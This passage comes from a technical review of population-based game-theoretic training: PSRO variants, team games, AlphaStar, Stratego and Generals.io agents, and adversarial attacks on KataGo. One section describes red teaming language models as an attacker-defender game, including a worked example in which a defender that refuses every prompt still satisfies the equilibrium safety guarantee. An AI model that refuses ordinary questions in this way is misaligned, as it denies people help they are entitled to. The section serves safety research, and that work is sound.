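Marris and colleagues prove that, with exact best responses, each version converges to its own kind of equilibrium in the full game. The argument is the same as for double oracle, and the number of rounds can still be exponential.

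They tested the method on three small games with exact payoffs and responses. In three-player Kuhn poker, projected replicator dynamics and alpha-Rank also led to populations that supported an equilibrium, so the mediator gave no clear advantage. In Trade Comm, two players must agree on a trade using one message each, and both score only if their trades match. All the exact coarse solvers reached the best total, while equal weights and projected replicator dynamics made no progress. In Sheriff, a smuggler negotiates a bribe with an inspector. The best coarse equilibrium gives the smuggler 13.64 and the inspector 2, while the best correlated equilibrium gives them 0.82 and 0. Joint PSRO found both equilibria.

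Part of this success came from how the software broke ties. When several actions were equally good, it always took the first one listed, which accidentally helped the players coordinate. Liu and colleagues removed this bias in 2024 by choosing evenly among tied actions. Joint PSRO still approached an equilibrium in Sheriff and Trade Comm, but no longer the one with the highest total payoff. In Trade Comm, the researchers also had to avoid starting from random play, because a partner who plays randomly ignores messages and so gives the sender no reason to prefer one message over another.

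Their own version, which stores all policies in a shared network, had the same difficulty in those games. It did better on a task in which one player controlled the front leg of a simulated cheetah and the other controlled the rear leg. Both were rewarded for speed. At first, the rear-leg player learned to lift its unskilled partner off the ground. After 16 rounds, the two ran together and got more reward on average than pairs trained by self-play.

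### Teams

Some games with many players are contests between two teams. If we treat each team as one player whose policy specifies what every member does, the game is a two-player zero-sum game and the earlier guarantees apply. The difficulty is training a whole team at once.

Xu, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Fictitious Cross-Play*, distinguish a local equilibrium, in which no member can help the team by changing strategy alone, from a global equilibrium, in which the team cannot gain even if its members change together. They illustrate the difference with rock-paper-scissors between teams of two. Each member chooses 0 or 1, and in the version their analysis uses, two 0s make rock, two 1s make scissors, and a 0 and a 1 make paper. If both teams play scissors, a member who switches alone turns the team's move into paper, which loses. Both members must switch to reach rock, which wins.

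Self-play gets stuck at scissors because each member learns separately, and larger teams make this worse. In another of Xu and colleagues' games, a team does best if all its members choose 0, but otherwise earns a point for each member who chooses 1. When ten members choose at random, a member's nine teammates all choose 0 in only one game in 512 on average, so choosing 1 nearly always earns the team more. For a broad class of self-play methods, the probability of missing the global equilibrium approaches 100% exponentially fast as the team grows.

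PSRO works better because it holds the opponents fixed, so the team faces a purely cooperative problem. It also draws a whole team policy at the start of a game, which lets teammates coordinate their randomness. Two members choosing independently could not play rock, paper and scissors with probability 1/3 each.

But PSRO is slow. A new team that starts from the previous team's networks tends to stay in the same local equilibrium, so each round has to train a new team from scratch, including how to cooperate. PSRO may also need many rounds to cover the possible team strategies.

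Fictitious Cross-Play divides the work between a main team and a series of counter-teams:

- **The main team** keeps its network from round to round. It plays 20% of its games against itself and the rest against its past versions and the counter-teams, meeting those that beat it more often.
- **Each counter-team** starts from scratch or from an early checkpoint and trains only against past versions of the main team. If it discovers a joint move such as rock, the main team has to learn to answer it.

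In team rock-paper-scissors, Fictitious Cross-Play quickly reached the global equilibrium, while PSRO with equal weights circled it and approached it slowly. In a grid battle between teams of three, trained attackers found an exploitability of 10.6 for Fictitious Cross-Play, 22.5 for PSRO with Nash weights and 28.7 for self-play. The self-play team stayed at the edge of the map, where anyone who advanced alone would face three opponents. The Fictitious Cross-Play team learned to wait and then attack together. In 11-a-side simulated football, Fictitious Cross-Play won at least 94% of its games against the hardest built-in team and against a program trained partly by imitation. Exploitability was too hard to estimate in this game.

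These results provide little evidence about equilibrium weights, because in large games the method replaces them with simple scores. The main team meets each opponent in proportion to how often that opponent beats it. A counter-team meets each opponent in proportion to its win rate times its loss rate against that opponent, which favours even matches.

### What equilibrium weights still offer

In *Code-Space Response Oracles* (2026), a language model writes the policies as code. The paper studies only two-player symmetric zero-sum games but describes its method as directly transferable to others. The loop does transfer, and so does the end of the double oracle proof, which shows that if no exact best response gains anything, no player can gain by changing alone. But this holds only while everyone else follows the same equilibrium. A designer who trains and deploys all the agents can arrange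 that or supply a mediator, but a designer who controls only one agent cannot.

Some games with partly shared interests keep more of the original guarantee. In a security game, a defender chooses which targets to protect and an attacker chooses which to attack, and they may value the targets differently. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (2014) proves that the equilibria are still interchangeable when the attacker cannot observe the defender's strategy, because each equilibrium corresponds to one in a related zero-sum game.

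Outside two-player zero-sum games, equilibrium weights do not guarantee a minimum payoff against unfamiliar opponents, but there is a practical reason to start from them. *Successful Nash Equilibrium Agent for a 3-Player Imperfect-Information Game* (2018) argues that an agent facing opponents of unknown skill needs a sound game-theoretic strategy, because trying only to exploit their mistakes is not enough.

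Ge and colleagues show that in a symmetric zero-sum game with more than two players, an agent can guarantee itself an average of about 0 only if its opponents all use the same strategy and change it slowly enough for the agent to learn it. Copying them is then enough, because everyone averages 0 when all play the same way. In the vote, the agent would watch which convention the others follow and adopt it. Ge and colleagues think large gaming platforms come close to these conditions. But the agent has to learn the convention from the opponents it meets, and a payoff table built only from its own population doesn't contain that information.

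## Results in large games and with language models

Most of the evidence so far comes from games small enough to solve exactly. Pipeline PSRO used equilibrium weights to train for a much larger game, Barrage Stratego. Among other programs for large games, AlphaStar's league, the best-known population, chose opponents by a simpler rule, and recent programs for Stratego and Generals.io kept no population.

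### AlphaStar's league

In 2019 DeepMind's StarCraft II program reached Grandmaster level and ranked above 99.8% of active human players. It trained in a league that regularly stored frozen copies of its members as future opponents. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, list the league's three kinds of member: main agents, main exploiters and league exploiters. The main exploiters looked for weaknesses in the main agents, and the league exploiters looked for them in the whole league.

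A main agent played 35% of its games by self-play and 50% against past members of the league. The other 15% were against past main exploiters and old versions of main agents that it could no longer beat. Among past members, the chance of meeting a given opponent was proportional to

(1 − x)^p,

where x is the learner's current probability of beating that opponent and p controls how strongly the rule favours hard opponents. Suppose a main agent beats three past opponents in 90%, 50% and 10% of games. With p = 1, it meets them with probabilities 1/15, 1/3 and 3/5. With p = 2, the probabilities are about 0.01, 0.23 and 0.76.

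This rule uses only the learner's own results, while a Nash solver also uses the opponents' results against each other. The weights change as the agent trains, so an opponent is rarely chosen once the agent has learned to beat it. But ten copies of one opponent together get ten times its weight, whereas under Nash weighting they would share the weight of one.

DeepMind calculated the Nash equilibrium of the AlphaStar league for purposes other than choosing training opponents. It fielded agents from the equilibrium's support in the first exhibition matches against professionals, and later used the equilibrium to check progress. Most of the weight kept moving to recent agents, which suggested that the league was not cycling through the same strategies. DeepMind also compared ways of choosing opponents and found that pure self-play gave a high rating but left agents worse at beating their own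 past versions. That comparison did not include Nash weights, so AlphaStar is evidence for training against a varied population but not for weighting it by equilibrium.

### Self-play that settles down

Policy-gradient methods, a standard family in reinforcement learning, adjust a network after each batch of games so that moves that did better than expected become more likely. Used in plain self-play, they tend to circle the equilibrium. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, proposed that modern versions avoid this if researchers tune them properly. One such version, magnetic mirror descent, chooses each new policy to maximise

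expected payoff − α × distance from a reference policy − (1/η) × distance from the current policy,

where distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The last term keeps each update small. If the reference policy chooses every move with equal probability, the middle term acts as a bonus for entropy and stops the policy from concentrating on a few moves. The widely used method PPO has an entropy bonus and a limit on update size too.

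With the bonus, when the policy stops changing in the four-strategy game, the probability of each strategy is proportional to exp(payoff/α). Rock, paper and scissors are then equally likely, and the fourth strategy always earns 0.4 more than they do, so it is exp(0.4/α) times as likely as each of them.

| α | Probability of the fourth strategy | Exploitability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 0.71 | 0.12 |
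| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.02 |
| 0.05 | 0.999 | 0.0004 |

Here, a single policy finds the fourth strategy, which iterated best response never finds, and it needs no population or payoff table. The policy is slightly biased away from the equilibrium. Lowering α reduces this bias, but if α is too small, the policy may start cycling again.

### Seven thousand training runs

Rudolph and colleagues wrote software that calculates exact exploitability for five fairly large games, usually in under two minutes. Two are versions of tic-tac-toe and two are versions of Hex, a game of connecting opposite sides of a board. In all four, players cannot see each other's moves, and in the "abrupt" version of each game, a player who picks an occupied cell loses the turn. The fifth game is Liar's Dice with two five-sided dice per player. Players can face between 6 million and 27 million situations in each of these games,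 compared with 936 in Leduc poker.

The researchers compared seven methods. Three were policy-gradient methods: PPO, its relative PPG, and magnetic mirror descent. The others were PSRO, neural fictitious self-play, ESCHER (a deep-learning version of counterfactual regret minimisation) and R-NaD, which also uses regularised self-play. For each method and game, they tried 50 settings with three random seeds, then ran the best five settings with ten new seeds. Tuning took 5,250 runs and the final comparison took 1,750, each lasting 10 million steps.

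The three policy-gradient methods did best, and about equally well. R-NaD and neural fictitious self-play sometimes matched them but usually did worse, PSRO was rarely competitive, and ESCHER never was. Matches between the trained policies gave a similar ranking.

The table shows PSRO's exploitability in the four board games, on a scale where 1 is the maximum. The last column comes from an extra test in which each new policy trained for 20 times as many games.

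| Game | Median over settings | Best tenth of settings | Best tenth, longer training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hidden tic-tac-toe | 0.99 | 0.79 or less | 0.88 or less |
| Hidden tic-tac-toe, abrupt | 0.99 | 0.80 or less | 0.93 or less |
| Hidden Hex | 1.00 | 0.72 or less | 0.97 or less |
| Hidden Hex, abrupt | 1.00 | 0.75 or less | 0.93 or less |

For comparison, Rudolph and colleagues trained opponents against their version of magnetic mirror descent, and those opponents gained about 0.14 in hidden tic-tac-toe and 0.20 in abrupt hidden Hex. These figures are only lower bounds on what an opponent could gain, but the method also did far better than PSRO in the exact measurements.

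Training each policy for longer made PSRO worse, probably because the total budget was fixed. If a game lasts ten moves, training one policy for 160,000 games uses 1.6 million steps, so a total budget of 10 million steps is enough for only about six policies. PSRO occasionally found an exact equilibrium in ordinary hidden Hex. That game is unusual because the first player has a deterministic strategy that always wins on a 3-by-3 board, so the population needs only one good policy and no mixture.

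Learning errors only partly explain why methods built on best responses are slow in these games. Rudolph and colleagues also ran fictitious play with exact best responses. After 512 rounds, its exploitability was still 0.10 in hidden tic-tac-toe and 0.29 in the abrupt version, while a version of counterfactual regret minimisation that discounts earlier regrets had reached 0.0004 in both. Double oracle weights its opponents differently, so this result does not directly apply to it.

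One likely reason earlier studies found policy gradients weak is the size of the entropy bonus. The best average results came with a coefficient between 0.05 and 0.2, while popular software libraries default to values between 0 and 0.01. Samuel Sokota, one of the researchers, adds in MIT's *In game theory, generalists sometimes win out over specialists* (2026) that the field had not done the engineering needed for a rigorous comparison.

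The result is strong evidence against the original PSRO, but weaker evidence against its later variants. Rudolph and colleagues tested none of those variants, and four of their five games are alike. Their PSRO trained its responses with DQN, an older algorithm that learns the value of each move and picks the best one, so each policy in the population was essentially deterministic. They also noted that every method was still improving when training stopped.

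The later variants have not yet answered the challenge on the same games. Zhang and colleagues tested Global PSRO on other games, including a version of Liar's Dice with only one three-sided die per player. Other researchers have improved the competing methods. *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces VRPO, which needed about 5% more computation than four other policy-gradient methods but had more than 15% lower exploitability on three of the five games. Ian Gemp, a game theorist at Google DeepMind who took no part in Rudolph and colleagues' study, welcomed its findings in MIT's report.

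Some policy-gradient methods work better than others. *Does a Toehold Make a Bidder Bolder?* (2026) applies several of them to a three-round takeover auction with about 6,655 states. PPG reached an exploitability of 0.0007, with similar results across all five seeds. PPO averaged 0.031 but varied a lot between seeds, and a simpler policy gradient got stuck near 0.37. These scores are for the average policy over the last part of training, so they still reflect some of the smoothing that fictitious play provides.

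### Stratego and Generals.io

Full Stratego has about 10^535 possible states, far more than the Barrage version. DeepMind's DeepNash was the first program to play the full game well. According to *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), it ranked third among players on the Gravon platform and won nearly every match against other programs. DeepNash used R-NaD, which runs self-play until it settles near a reference policy, makes the result the new reference, and repeats.

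Moving the reference removes the bias that the entropy bonus leaves. In the four-strategy game with α = 0.2, the first pass gives the fourth strategy a probability of 0.71, as before. Each further pass multiplies its probability relative to each other strategy by exp(2), or about 7.4. Its probability rises to 0.95 and then 0.993, and exploitability falls from 0.12 to 0.02 and then 0.003. R-NaD therefore approaches an equilibrium of the full game through a sequence of references, without a meta-game between stored policies.

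*Superhuman AI for Stratego Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning and Test-Time Search* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) reports a stronger result at a cost of a few thousand dollars. Its program, Ataraxos, also learned from self-play with a regularised policy gradient. Slashdot's *AI Has Finally Learned To Play Stratego* (2026) says that Ataraxos trained on 163 million games and that a second network estimates what the opponent's hidden pieces are. Ataraxos uses these estimates to search ahead during a game, so part of its strength comes from search rather than training.

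According to AtaraxosAI's *Ataraxos vs. Pim Niemeijer*, the program won 15 games, drew four and lost one against Niemeijer, a four-time world champion. Niemeijer knew that its strategy was fixed throughout the series, so he could look for weaknesses and exploit them in later games. But he had only 20 games, far fewer than the millions a trained attacker can play. Zewe (2026), in *This game-playing AI is the new champ at Stratego*, reports that the system also outperformed top human players in other strategic games.

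Straka and colleagues asked whether choosing opponents from a population is necessary in a large game. They studied Generals.io, in which two players build armies on a grid and try to capture each other's base, seeing only the cells next to their own territory. Their agent trained for seven days on four graphics processors, always playing against its current policy. Its reward depended only on whether it won or lost.

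Over two months on the public ladder, the agent came first in all ten weekly rankings and won 82.5% of its 1,147 rated games. It beat the two strongest human players by 189 games to 67 and 32 to 18. It also beat zero v3, an earlier program that had trained with a population of three models, by 22 games to 1. But the two programs differ in many other ways, including their networks and rewards.

Straka and colleagues did keep a kind of memory of past policies. After each training step, they updated a running average of the network's parameters:

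new average = 0.999 × old average + 0.001 × current parameters.

The averaged network combines parameters from roughly the last thousand steps, and the researchers suggest that it retains skills against opponents that the current policy no longer meets. From step 4,000 on, it was always stronger than the current network, by an average of 65 Elo points, equivalent to winning 59% of games. By step 39,000 the lead had fallen to 32 points. Fictitious play's guarantee does not apply here, because averaging parameters is different from drawing one of the past policies at random.

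These results show that an agent can reach the top of a large game without equilibrium weights. They leave open whether such weights would help, because the researchers did not train a comparable agent with a population, or train an attacker to look for weaknesses.

### Strong programs and trained attackers

Good results against ordinary opponents can hide a program's weaknesses, and the best-known example is from Go. In 2022, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained attackers against KataGo, a superhuman Go program that had learned mainly by self-play. They kept KataGo's network fixed, so each attacker was an approximate best response to it. The attackers won more than 97% of games even when KataGo searched deeply enough to play at superhuman strength. The attackers were not strong players in general, since amateurs could beat them, but they won by leading KataGo into positions where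 it made serious mistakes.

Later work tested several defences: training KataGo on positions from the attacks, repeatedly training attacker and defender against each other, and using a different type of network. Some stopped the known attacks, but newly trained attackers still won most games against every defended program.

Go has no hidden information, so self-play should eventually improve toward an unbeatable policy. KataGo had become far stronger than any human without coming close to that policy, and its self-play games rarely included the positions that exposed the weakness. Trained attackers supply such positions when added to the pool of opponents, as the oracle's best responses do in PSRO. But progress can be slow. In the repeated defence, each round mainly fixed the weaknesses already found. None of these experiments weighted the attackers by an equilibrium, so the results support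 searching for best responses rather than relying on self-play alone, but they don't show how to weight those responses.

Training with PSRO does not by itself prevent such attacks. *Reinforcement Learning* describes a test in a two-player fighting game that used PPO to train attackers against fixed policies. The attackers beat a PSRO policy 97% of the time from one side of the screen and 88% from the other. Against a policy trained only on the single-player game, they won 99% of the time from either side. PSRO helped a little, but the test used only the PSRO policy with the highest Elo rating, not the whole mixture.

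### Attacking and defending language models

Red teaming means trying to make a system misbehave in order to find its weaknesses. One language model can act as the attacker by writing prompts, while another acts as the defender by answering them. Each policy is a language model with particular parameters. The payoff is based on the scores a separate model gives the answers, averaged over many conversations. A best response is a model fine-tuned to maximize its payoff against the other side's current mixture of policies.

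The red teaming game, which Chengdong Ma and colleagues introduced in 2023, applies PSRO to conversations between attacking and defending language models. It builds a population of attackers, computes an equilibrium of the meta-game, and trains new models against it. A bonus for attacks that differ in meaning keeps the attackers from all finding the same weakness. The researchers reported that the method produced more varied attacks and safer defenders than hand-designed red teaming. That comparison does not isolate the effect of equilibrium weights, because hand-designed tests differ from the method in many other ways.

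More recent methods mostly train attacker and defender together without storing a population. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) treats the contest as a zero-sum game. In its experiments, training the two together produced more varied attackers than training against a fixed defender, and more robust defenders than training against a fixed attacker.

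The same paper proves that a defender at equilibrium gives a safe answer to every prompt, meaning one with a reward of at least 0. The proof assumes that a plain refusal earns 0. A defender can then guarantee 0 by refusing everything, so the value of the game is at least 0, and an equilibrium strategy earns at least that value against any prompt.

This guarantee is weaker than it sounds. Suppose the attacker can send two prompts, with these rewards to the defender:

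| | Refuse | Comply |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful request | 0 | −1 |
| Ordinary question | 0 | 1 |

The attacker gains when the defender's reward is low, so it always sends the harmful request. A defender that refuses both prompts is then at equilibrium, because it cannot earn more against that attacker, but it is useless to anyone with an ordinary question. If the defender chooses its answers at random, the guarantee covers only its average reward. A defender still averages 0 if half its answers are good, worth 1 each, and half are harmful, worth −1 each. The whole result also depends on the scoring model detecting harm.

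*MAGIC* (2026) avoids the first problem by using a subgame perfect equilibrium, in which the defender must give the best answer to every prompt, including those the attacker never sends. In the example, the defender has to refuse the harmful request and answer the ordinary question.

*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) gives attacker and defender separate objectives instead of opposite ones. Its analysis shows that if the defender can choose its answer to each prompt separately, its best answers do not depend on the attacker. This is because the defender sees the prompt before it responds, whereas a player of rock-paper-scissors has to guess the opponent's move. Given those answers, the attacker can look for the prompts that suit it best.

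In that idealised setting, the weights on attackers would not matter as long as every prompt appeared in training. In a real language model, however, a change that improves one answer also affects others, and training covers only a tiny share of possible prompts. The choice of attackers therefore matters, because it determines which prompts the defender practises on and which it may forget. An equilibrium mixture is one way to choose them, but these three papers do not compare it with simpler weights.

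A language model can also serve as the oracle. In *Code-Space Response Oracles*, the model receives a description of the game and the opponents and seeks a best response by writing a policy as a program. People can read this program much more easily than the parameters of a neural network.

### Environments and fields of view as moves

In the meta-game, an agent can play against an adversary that sets its environment instead of against another agent. In *Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning for Underspecified Environments* (Lanier, McAleer and colleagues, 2022), the adversary chooses conditions such as the layout of a warehouse or the forces acting on a robot. An equilibrium strategy protects the agent against the worst conditions the adversary can choose.

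The adversary may choose conditions in which nobody could succeed. Suppose a robot earns 2 for fetching a bowl from the left cabinet, 1 for fetching it from the middle one, and 0 for not trying. It loses 1 if it tries the right cabinet, which is locked. The adversary always puts the bowl in the locked cabinet, so the robot learns to do nothing.

Lanier and colleagues set a minimum reward and heavily penalised the adversary for choosing conditions in which no agent could reach it. With a minimum of 1, the adversary in the example moves the bowl to the middle cabinet, and the robot learns to fetch it. The researchers approximated the equilibrium with a version of PSRO, which they chose largely because it is easy to add to existing reinforcement-learning software. In a grid world and three simulated robot tasks, the resulting agents did better in the worst feasible conditions than agents trained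 with three other objectives, including the ordinary worst-case objective. The researchers also used PSRO for the other game-based objectives, so the results support the penalty but don't show that PSRO is better than other algorithms.

*Games Over Observation Spaces in Multi-Agent Capture the Flag* (Frost, Amir and Bopardikar, 2026) uses double oracle to choose what a team can see. All the defenders follow one fixed rule, such as moving towards the nearest attacker. Before the game, a coordinator hides parts of the map from each defender, which makes them behave differently from each other. With five defenders on a map of 200 locations, there could be as many as 2^1000 ways to do this, so nobody could write out the full payoff table.

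The attackers choose from a short list of fixed rules, so their exact best response is easy to find. A neural network searches for good ways to restrict the defenders' views. Against the listed attackers, the expected number of captures fell from 1 to 0 in a small grid and from 2 to 0 on a street map with 200 locations. Frost and colleagues compared the defence with one that could see the whole map, so the result shows the benefit of restricting views more than the benefit of equilibrium weights. The defence also gives no protection against an attacker whose rule is not on the list.
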